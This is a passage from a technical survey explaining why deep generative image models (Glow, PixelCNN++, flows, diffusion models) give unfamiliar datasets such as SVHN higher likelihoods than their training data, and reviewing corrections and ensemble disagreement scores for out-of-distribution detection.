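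Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the reversal and that a second-order expansion is far too coarse. The first conclusion seems right, but the second may go too far, since the assumption of uncorrelated pixels could account for much of the failure. For example, a Gaussian model might exactly fit two neighbouring pixels that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A second dataset with the same correlation but half the variance would then have an average log-likelihood 0.5 nats higher than that of the training data (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), as the variance rule predicts. Adding independent noise of variance 0.05 to each pixel of the second dataset raises the pixel variance only to 0.55, but lowers the average log-likelihood to 2 nats below that of the training data. This happens because neighbouring pixels rarely differ much in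 the training data, so the model assigns low likelihood to the differences that noise creates. The second-order formula is exact for a Gaussian, so it predicts this drop if it includes the correlations.

### Averaging five models

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested whether the problem came from using a single setting of the parameters. They trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods for each image. The histogram hardly changed, and SVHN images still had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images.

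The mean of five positive numbers is at least a fifth of the largest, so the logarithm of the five models' average likelihood is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, below the highest of their log-likelihoods. SVHN's lead was about 3,300 bits, so averaging could have removed it only if each of the five models had given SVHN a low likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues call their ensemble a crude approximation to Bayesian inference. The test also does not show how much the five models disagreed about the SVHN images, which the WAIC score, proposed the same year, is meant to measure.

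### SVHN's two halves

Much of this evidence rests on SVHN, whose 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images turned out to come from different distributions, although researchers had assumed they came from the same one. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) showed this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a pretrained classifier computes for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. Two random samples of 10,000 SVHN training images were 3.3 apart, but a training sample and a test sample were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

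Xiao and colleagues then trained a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder on SVHN. Both gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images, even though training had maximised the likelihood of the training images. They infer that the test set covers part of the same range of images but contains a larger share of easy ones. The mismatch makes little difference to a classifier's test loss, which may be why nobody had noticed it. To fix it, they pooled all the images and split them again at random. In the resulting dataset, SVHN-Remix, the distance between training and test samples falls to 3.3, and the training images now score slightly higher than the test images.

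Nalisnick and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10-trained Glow on SVHN's test images, which are the easier part of that dataset. This may account for some of the 1.075-bit gap, and a repeat with SVHN-Remix would probably give a smaller one. When a model is trained on SVHN instead, its familiar test images are unusually easy, which makes CIFAR-10 seem easier to detect than it is. The mismatch cannot fully explain the reversal, because it also occurs with MNIST digits, flat images, and CIFAR-10 under an ImageNet-trained model.

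### Flows, transformers and diffusion models since 2025

The reversal has persisted through eight years of better models. Kim and Yoon tested residual flows, a more flexible design than Glow. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), Bomatter, Geary and Gouk used flow matching, a recent method that trains a network to transform noise into images along continuous paths. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for detecting unfamiliar images by their low likelihood.

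| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Residual flow | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5 | 49.6 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 72.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The residual flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the house number the higher likelihood in more than 97% of pairs. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the model gave the 150 lowest likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on SVHN, by contrast, detect the other datasets almost perfectly, so the asymmetry seen in 2018 remains.

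The reversal did not recur for one of the original pairs. The residual flow trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 88.0%. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single grey channel three times to imitate colour. These changes may have affected the result, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

Datasets differ from each other in many ways at once, so Bomatter and colleagues scored altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test images instead. Added noise was easy to detect, with an AUROC of about 100%. The AUROC was only 20% for blurred images and 19% for images with reduced contrast, which means the model tended to give the same photographs higher likelihoods when they lost detail.

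For autoregressive transformers, the evidence comes mainly from rankings within a single dataset. iGPT, a 2020 model, predicts an image pixel by pixel, the way a language model predicts text. Lu and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, ranked the test images by likelihood, and compared the order with how well each image compresses as a JPEG. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.73 for iGPT, 0.90 for PixelCNN++, and 0.76 for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The models' rankings also correlated with one another, at 0.75 between iGPT and each of the other two.

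Lu and colleagues retrained iGPT on only the lowest-likelihood image in the CIFAR-10 training set. A model can learn almost nothing about animals and vehicles from one image, yet this one ranked the test images almost exactly as the fully trained model did, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 at two points in training. The correlations were 0.89 and 0.84 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. An untrained iGPT's ranking was unrelated to the trained model's, so the tendency to assign simple images higher likelihoods develops during training, even though it hardly depends on the training images. For iGPT and Glow, the likelihood ranking is therefore a poor indicator of what the model could have learned from its training data.

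Diffusion models have not escaped the problem either. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that it still gave SVHN higher likelihoods. A natural alternative is to add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and treat a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. But a diffusion model's likelihood bound is itself a weighted sum of such denoising errors, so one might expect similar trouble. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that the errors can reverse as well. At a given noise level, for a model that denoises its own training distribution as well as possible,

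average error on unfamiliar images − average error on familiar images = (U_q − U_p) + M

U_q is the error that would remain if the denoiser were ideal for the unfamiliar images, and U_p is the corresponding error for the familiar ones. M measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. If the unfamiliar images are much easier to denoise, U_q − U_p is negative enough to outweigh M, and the unfamiliar images have the smaller error. This could still happen with better training, because the formula already assumes a perfectly trained denoiser.

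Likelihood separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN much better when the density model is fitted to a classifier's internal features instead of pixels. Ding and colleagues showed this with a diffusion model and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The method depends heavily on the choice of features, however. They also ran a larger test, with ImageNet as the familiar data and four other collections as unfamiliar, using features from two networks trained without labels. The average AUROC was 93.2% with features from DINOv2 but only 63.8% with features from MAE.

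The reversal also occurs outside photography. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports it in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Resampling that smoothed the signals raised their likelihood, and the most strongly smoothed signals had the highest likelihood. Segments with completely flat channels also had high likelihoods. In tabular data, where each input is a row of separate measurements, the reversal appears to be rare, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why.

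## How much of the failure comes from ignorance, and how much from density itself?

A model may give unfamiliar images high likelihoods because density is a poor measure of novelty, in which case even the exact density would be misleading. It may also have estimated the density wrongly because of its architecture or training. Or the training data may not determine the parameters, so that other settings fit the data about as well but give the same images very different likelihoods. Only this last case is epistemic uncertainty about the parameters. An ensemble can reveal it, because its members will give those images different likelihoods. But an ensemble won't reveal an error that all its members share, and it doesn't help when the exact density is misleading.

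### Where the samples of a Gaussian fall

The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a small colour image, shows how an exact density can mislead. At distance r from the origin, its log density is

log p(x) = −1,536 log 2π − r²/2

which is highest at the origin. But r² is a sum of 3,072 squared numbers that each average 1, so it is close to 3,072 for nearly every sample (its standard deviation is only 78). Samples therefore fall in a thin shell about 55.4 from the origin, where the log density is 1,536 nats lower than at the origin itself.

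Samples almost never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², while the density inside the smaller ball is at most e¹⁵³⁶, or about 2²²¹⁶, times the density at the shell. The chance that a sample lands within half the shell's radius is therefore below 2⁻⁸⁵⁶.

In information theory, a distribution's typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of the distribution's own samples. Nearly all samples fall in this set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that unfamiliar images can have high density and still lie outside it. The paper's FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tried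 but never generated one, and its CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number.

Glow, however, places the codes of house numbers about as far from the centre of its Gaussian as those of photographs. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues measured a lead in likelihood of 1.075 bits per dimension for house numbers over photographs, and it came from the flow's volume term. If that term were the same for every image, house numbers at the centre would lead by at most 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. If typicality explains the reversal, it must therefore be the typicality of whole images under the model, not of their codes under the Gaussian.

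### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea into a test that treats unusually high likelihoods as suspiciously as unusually low ones. For a batch of M inputs, they compute

ε̂ = | average of −log p(x | θ) over the batch − average of −log p(x | θ) over the training set |

and flag the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of M held-out familiar images and take the value that 99% of those batches stay below. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of letters.

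| Model and training set | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Larger batches help only if the average likelihoods differ. PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost identical distributions of likelihood, so the test failed at every batch size. A different test that also used the images flagged every batch of ten. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of CelebA's own test images was, so any threshold strict enough to reject CIFAR-10 would also reject the CelebA test images. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the likelihoods of these models have a limitation that seems worse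 than the one they reported in 2018.

The test can also score single images. In Kim and Yoon's experiments with a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 2.6% to 88.7% but lowered it for CelebA from 63.5% to 36.3%.

The typical set is also not the only small set with high probability, so those two properties alone don't justify using it as the standard of normality. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives the example of a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, but typical sequences have about 75% heads. If we replace one typical sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence, the new set is just as small and slightly more probable. A test based on the new set would accept all heads and flag the typical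 sequence we removed.

Zhang and colleagues also show that any score based on density alone can miss a large change in the distribution. If we draw points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, all the points end up in two of the four quadrants. Each point keeps the same density under the Gaussian, so neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can detect the change. They prove that for every test of single inputs, even one with access to the exact density, there is some alternative distribution against which it does no better than guessing.

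Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a version of the test that measures how far a flow's code lies from the Gaussian shell. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images. Yet Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, could see the outlines of digits in the codes that a FashionMNIST-trained flow gave to MNIST images. These codes do not look like Gaussian noise, whatever their distance from the origin. Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use this kind of evidence by mapping training images to white noise and flagging an input if its transformed version does not look like white noise.

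### Reordering densities by changing coordinates

A density depends on the coordinates we use to describe the data. Suppose a pixel's brightness v lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2v, which is 1.6 at v = 0.8 and 0.4 at v = 0.2. If we store v⁴ instead, the change-of-variables formula gives a density of 1/(2v²), which is 0.78 at v = 0.8 and 12.5 at v = 0.2. Every range of brightness is as probable as before, but the darker value now has the higher density.

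Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that one can impose almost any ranking this way. Choose a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and replace the last coordinate of x with

z = ∫ p(x) / s(x), integrated along the last coordinate up to x

An invertible map that stretches space by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point changes the density of x from p(x) to s(x). If s is constant, every input has the same density, so neither Bishop's rule nor the typicality test can separate outliers from normal inputs. A second theorem shows that in two or more dimensions, a continuous, invertible map can swap any two inputs and leave the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow's codes follow a standard Gaussian, that does not determine the density of any particular image.

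They also give an example that uses ordinary pixel colours rather than artificial coordinates. About one pixel in 1,001 is white, with colour values spread over a cube of side 1. Nearly all the others are shades of black, spread over a cube of side 10. Black pixels are a thousand times as common but occupy a thousand times the volume, so the two densities are equal. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities are equal only if it is 1/1001.) Even with a perfect density model, no density threshold could flag the white pixels and accept the black ones.

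Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, given unlimited data and capacity, an anomaly detector's result should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. The principle is appealing because a photograph shows the same object in any file format. A perfect classifier meets the same requirement, because one can undo the change of coordinates and then classify.

But the principle is too strong, because it rules out every detector that relies on the distribution alone, including those that never compute a density. Suppose a detector uses only the exact distribution and the input, and a map swaps inputs a and b without altering the distribution. The principle requires a to get the same verdict after the map as before. After the map, a has the coordinates that b had and the distribution is unchanged, so the detector must give a the verdict it used to give b. The original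 verdicts for a and b must therefore be the same. Since this holds for every pair of inputs, the detector must flag everything or nothing.

A classifier avoids this problem because its labels provide extra information. An anomaly detector likewise needs information from outside the distribution, such as which coordinates are meaningful or what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh reach a similar conclusion and ask researchers to state such assumptions explicitly. One way to make an assumption explicit is to divide the density by a second density chosen to represent anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

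The argument is weaker as an explanation of the reversal in image models. It shows that densities could come out in any order, but not why smooth images consistently score higher than busy ones. It also does not apply directly to discrete data, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, because renaming the possible images does not change their probabilities. PixelCNN++ gives probabilities to whole-number pixel values, so the choice of coordinates cannot have caused its reversal, yet its gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is almost the same as Glow's.

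The theorems also assume that the true density is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues point out that an input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere, which is correct but doesn't help much in ordinary pixel coordinates. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and an image of a house number differs from the nearest possible photograph by ten levels in each of its 3,072 brightness values. Its log density would then be about 150,000 nats below that of a typical noisy copy of the photograph, so a perfect model would still reject it easily.

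### The case for misestimation

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If house numbers have zero density under that distribution, Bishop's rule works perfectly with the exact density, and any high density that a model assigns them is an error. They admit that the zero-density assumption can't be tested.

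They defend it by arguing that if house numbers did have positive density, no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, and a wrong model might outperform the right one. They demonstrated the second consequence by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and briefly training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true density, but it was better at detecting CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%. These consequences are awkward, but they don't make the alternative false, since many ordinary classification problems also have overlapping classes.

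A model can generate good images and still make such errors. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images and gives zero probability to 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of the total probability to those 10,000, each of them has a probability of 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ for each real image. The model then ranks every impossible image above every real one. Yet 99% of its samples are real images, and its average negative log-likelihood on real images rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83. With only 100 impossible images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average rises by just 0.0001 nats. Test-set likelihood, the usual measure of a density model's quality, would therefore barely change.

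Errors of this sort can also persist with unlimited data. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) fit a single bell curve to data in which zero is highly atypical, and the best-fitting curve peaks almost exactly at zero. They consider image models likely to be misspecified too, meaning that no setting of their parameters matches the true distribution. More data would not move the curve's peak, and a posterior over its parameters would only narrow around the wrong answer, so the error does not come from uncertainty about the parameters.

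### What the layers of a flow learn

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the misestimation to the way flows process images. RealNVP, an earlier flow, and Glow both consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, a, unchanged and transforms the other part, b, into

(b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from a. The layer's contribution to the volume term is the sum of its scales, so training pushes the scales up. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains of b after the shift, which lowers the density of the code. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood overall only if −t(a) is close to b, so an image gets a high likelihood whenever the network can predict b from a.

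In many layers, a and b alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values whether or not the picture resembles the training data. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well, and its scales were largest in flat areas such as black backgrounds. Smooth images are the easiest to predict, which explains the direction of the reversal.

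Kirichenko and colleagues then split images into a top and a bottom half, so that the network could no longer predict pixels from their neighbours. A network trained only on clothing should not be able to predict half of a digit from the other half, but the later layers did so almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer retrieved it.

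They tested this explanation by passing the network's internal signals through a narrow layer of 100, 50 or 10 numbers, which made it harder for the network to copy pixels. MNIST's likelihood then fell below FashionMNIST's, which stayed the same. This is good evidence that copying local patterns causes the reversal for that pair. The narrow layer worked less well with CelebA as the training set, where SVHN kept a slightly higher likelihood.

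### Dividing the likelihood into divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, look at the average log-likelihood that a model P_θ gives to images from any distribution Q:

E_Q[log p(x | θ)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

The divergence measures how badly the model fits Q, which is what we would like to detect. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied Q is and has nothing to do with the model. If P is the familiar distribution, the unfamiliar images get the higher average whenever

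H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P_θ) < H(P) + KL(P ‖ P_θ)

A model may fit Q much worse than P and still give Q higher likelihoods on average, as long as Q has much lower entropy. If the gap between the average log-likelihoods is large compared with the spread of the two sets of log-likelihoods, most individual images from Q will also have higher likelihoods than images from P. For instance, if the gap is five standard deviations, the image from Q will have the higher likelihood in at least 96% of pairs with one image from each distribution.

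Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy and divergence terms, since entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but likelihoods reported since 2018 give bounds. No model can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the data, so SVHN's entropy is at most the 2.057 bits per dimension that the SVHN-trained Glow used. The CIFAR-10-trained Glow used about 1,000 more bits per SVHN image than the SVHN-trained one, so its divergence from SVHN is at least that large. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model DiffEnc used 2.64 bits per dimension and the 2018 Glow used 3.464, so Glow diverged from its own training distribution by at least 0.82 bits per dimension.

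If we estimate the entropies of SVHN and CIFAR-10 as 2.057 and 2.64 bits, the difference in entropy explains 0.58 bits of SVHN's 1.075-bit lead. The other 0.49 comes from Glow's poor fit to CIFAR-10. This division is very rough. If a stronger model could encode SVHN in 1.6 bits, entropy would explain nearly the whole lead.

Kim and Yoon's experiments provide a cleaner check, because they removed SVHN's lead by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.56 brightness levels. This noise has an entropy of log₂(2.56 · √(2πe)), or about 3.4 bits per dimension. The noisy images must have at least as much entropy as the noise, so no model could encode them in fewer than 3.4 bits per dimension on average, which is close to what Glow needs for CIFAR-10. At this noise level, entropy alone can therefore remove nearly all of the lead, regardless of what the model has learned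 about house numbers.

Kim and Yoon built a detector on this idea. It compares each test image with the training images, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and adds more noise to the image the less similar it is to any of them. A flow then scores the noisy result. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rises from 2.6% to 99.2%, but most of the gain comes from the pretrained features. The similarity score alone reaches 99.5%, and it matches or beats the full method on nine of ten dataset pairs. When the flow receives only noise, at the strength chosen for the image, the AUROC is 99.4%.

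They also replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately (AUROC 75.9%). The full method then reached 81.6% with SVHN as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. They present this as evidence that the flow adds information, but the same flow had reached 99.7% on that pair without added noise, so the noise had destroyed most of what its likelihood could detect.

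The entropy account still allows for misestimation. If the model matched the familiar distribution exactly and house numbers had zero density under it, the divergence would be infinite and no difference in entropy could outweigh it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Their equation shows how a difference in entropy can outweigh a moderate divergence, but not why the divergence is moderate. The local patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues found in flows offer one reason.

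### High density with almost no probability

Images of one kind usually vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can vary and still be an image of that kind. For example, a point on a circle drawn on paper has intrinsic dimension 1, although the paper has two dimensions. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can give simple images a very high density but almost no probability because these images lie on a surface of low intrinsic dimension.

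Their example is a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussians. The first has most of the probability and is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The second has a small share δ of the probability and is wide in only one direction. At their centres, the second has the higher density whenever ε is less than about σδ. If σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, its density is ten times higher, although it produces only one sample in a million.

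The bound on the divergence suggests that the CIFAR-10-trained Glow gives typical SVHN images a total probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. These images occupy a volume of roughly 2 to the power of their entropy in bits, and the total probability is this volume multiplied by the density the model gives them. This explains why the model never generates a house number despite giving house numbers high densities.

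Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the two datasets probably don't overlap, but they reject poor fit as the explanation. Their FashionMNIST-trained flow gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than its own generated samples. The model's density is exact for those samples by definition, so misestimation cannot explain why density fails to separate them from the digits. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. The model is wrong about the true data in putting any probability on digits, but that probability is negligible. The digits still have higher densities than the model's own samples because they occupy so little volume.

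### What the data leave open

No realistic training set is large enough to correct an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the probability of house numbers, and moving all of that probability back to real photographs would improve their average log-likelihood by only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The density of house numbers therefore depends on the architecture and the training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues prove more generally that, for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density agrees with it on every training image and is as high as we like on any other finite set of images. They construct it by keeping the original density in tiny balls around the training images and moving the remaining probability to balls around the others.

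In this sense, the high likelihood of house-number images reflects ignorance. But uncertainty about the parameters will reveal that ignorance only if plausible settings of the same network assign these images different likelihoods, and the architecture may make the likelihoods similar. Nalisnick and colleagues' results from averaging five Glow models, and their formula for constant-volume flows, both suggest that it does.

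Zhang and colleagues showed that other settings exist by training PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST while lowering that of MNIST. Averaged over five runs, the AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same with RealNVP, but found that the separation did not extend to other datasets. A flow trained to assign high likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and low ones to CelebA still assigned SVHN about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10.

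A posterior multiplies the likelihoods of all the training images, so a loss of 12 nats per image would add up to 720,000 nats over FashionMNIST's 60,000 images. Unless the prior strongly favoured the settings that recognise MNIST as unfamiliar, an exact posterior would practically exclude them, because the settings found by ordinary training would have about e⁷²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times their weight. This estimate is rough, because the 12 nats come from held-out images and separate runs of the same method already differ by about 6.

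The ranking of these datasets therefore probably comes more from density itself and from errors that plausible models share than from uncertainty about the parameters. The models could still assign different likelihoods to a digit or a house number, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's approach needs only these differences to work.

### Correcting the likelihood of a single model

Several methods correct the likelihood without looking at any other parameter settings. Kamkari and colleagues accept an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image. Complexity corrections adjust the likelihood for how well a standard image compressor does on the same image. Likelihood ratios divide it by the likelihood from a reference model,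 which removes the entropy term on average:

E_Q[log p(x | θ) − log r(x)] = KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ P_θ)

where R is the reference model and r its density. The table compares the AUROC of these scores, in per cent, in two sets of experiments with different flows.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Kamkari and colleagues | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Kim and Yoon | SVHN against CIFAR-10, Kamkari and colleagues | SVHN against CIFAR-10, Kim and Yoon |
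|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.3 | 2.6 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Complexity correction | 83.5 | 79.4 | 77.1 | 99.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 29.9 | 85.1 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Typicality | – | 88.7 | – | 99.4 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 93.6 | – | 98.7 | – |

The first dataset in each pair is the familiar one. Results for likelihood ratios vary widely, perhaps because the two teams used different reference models. In Kamkari and colleagues' experiments, both the ratio and the complexity correction did worse than plain likelihood on the easy pair, which plain likelihood handles well. The intrinsic-dimension method improved results on the difficult pair without worsening them on the easy one. It worked equally well with a diffusion model, raising the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 6.4% to 94.4%. These figures are somewhat flattering because the AUROC assumes the best setting of the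 method's two thresholds for each rate of false alarms, which one could not choose without seeing the unfamiliar images. With CelebA as the unfamiliar set, the flow's AUROC rose only from 39.1% to 65.5%.

Likelihood regret, which applies to variational autoencoders, compares the likelihood that the trained model gives an image with the likelihood after fitting the distribution of codes to that one image. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say it succeeds where other ratios work poorly for these models, and they note that it also controls for entropy.

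Another approach is to change the density model's input. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on features from an image classifier instead of pixels, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6% to 73%, and for CelebA against SVHN from 6% to nearly 100%. The features still had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixel data, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. Ding and colleagues' 2025 results with diffusion models fitted to features support the same conclusion.

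None of these corrections estimates epistemic uncertainty, yet some turn a worse-than-chance detector into a good one. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related point about classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can label an image of something else with high confidence, so its uncertainty about the label does not show whether the image is unlike the training data.

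## Does averaging many models help, or must their disagreement be measured?

Using several plausible models requires a rule for combining their likelihoods into a score. The simplest is to average them, but an average hides epistemic uncertainty, as the two-coin example showed. Several other scores reflect the differences between the models. They are not interchangeable, and one of the best known can fail in the same way as a single model's likelihood.

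### The average follows the highest member

Suppose we have M parameter settings θ₁ to θ_M, sampled from the posterior or trained separately. The averaged likelihood of an input x is

p(x | 𝒟) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | 𝒟) dθ ≈ (1/M) · Σ p(x | θₘ)

This average is the correct Bayesian probability, or density, of seeing x as the next observation. It is a poor warning signal because likelihoods of complex inputs differ by enormous factors between models, so one large term usually makes up nearly the whole sum. As with the five averaged Glows, the log of the average over M models is at most log M below the highest log-likelihood, which is only 5.3 nats even for 200 models. Adding models therefore does little to lower the average, and each new model adds another chance that one is badly overconfident.

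Here are invented log-likelihoods, in nats, from five models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | −1000 | −1000.5 | −1001 | −999.5 | −1000 |
| Unfamiliar input | −700 | −720 | −690 | −735 | −710 |

All five models make the usual mistake of assigning the unfamiliar input a higher likelihood than the familiar one. Averaging does not correct this, since the log of the averaged likelihood is −1000.1 for the familiar input and −691.6 for the unfamiliar one. Model 3 contributes 99.995% of the sum for the unfamiliar input. If the other four had each assigned it a log-likelihood of −10,000, the log of the average would have dropped by less than 0.0001 nats.

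The models' likelihoods for the familiar input are all within a factor of 4.5 of one another, while those for the unfamiliar input span a factor of e⁴⁵. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato propose looking only at this spread and ignoring how high the likelihoods are.

### Four scores for the same five numbers

Their score starts by dividing each likelihood by the sum of all of them, which gives weights that add up to 1:

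wₘ = p(x | θₘ) / Σ p(x | θₖ)

D(x) = 1 / Σ wₘ²

If all the models agree, each weight is 1/M and D equals M. If one model dominates, its weight is close to 1 and D falls to 1. A low score therefore means strong disagreement. Glazunov and Zarras suggest two alternatives. One is the entropy of the same weights,

H(w) = −Σ wₘ log wₘ

which runs from 0, when one model dominates, to log M, when all agree. The other is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, with no normalisation, which is 0 when all agree and has no upper limit.

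The WAIC score, which Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, applied to ensembles of generative models, combines level and spread:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x | θₘ) − variance of log p(x | θₘ)

A low value marks an input as unfamiliar, either because its likelihood is low or because the models disagree about it.

The table applies all of these to the five models. The last column keeps the unfamiliar input's mean log-likelihood but moves each model's value halfway towards that mean. The variances and standard deviations use the divisor M − 1.

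| Score | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of averaged likelihood | −1000.1 | −691.6 | −702.1 |
| D, from 1 to 5 | 4.09 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Entropy of the weights, from 0 to 1.61 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| WAIC | −1000.5 | −1016 | −787 |

D, the entropy and the standard deviation rank the unfamiliar input correctly in both columns. WAIC gets the first right and the second wrong.

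The two scores based on weights hardly change when the spread is halved, because they have already reached the end of their range. This could be a serious drawback for images. If two models differ by 0.001 bits per dimension on a small colour image, one gives it more than eight times the likelihood the other does. At 0.01 bits per dimension, the factor is nearly two billion. So if the members of an ensemble differ by that much on familiar photographs, D will be close to 1 for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, though the standard deviation could still separate the two.

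None of these scores distinguishes disagreement about a particular input from a general difference in fit. If one model gives every image a log-likelihood 20 nats higher than the others do, it will take nearly all the weight and raise the standard deviation for every image. Subtracting each model's average log-likelihood on held-out familiar data would remove this constant offset, but the scores defined above do not include that step.

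### What the models would learn from the input

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato justify their score by asking how much the posterior would change if x joined the training data. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | 𝒟, x) = p(θ | 𝒟) · p(x | θ) / p(x | 𝒟)

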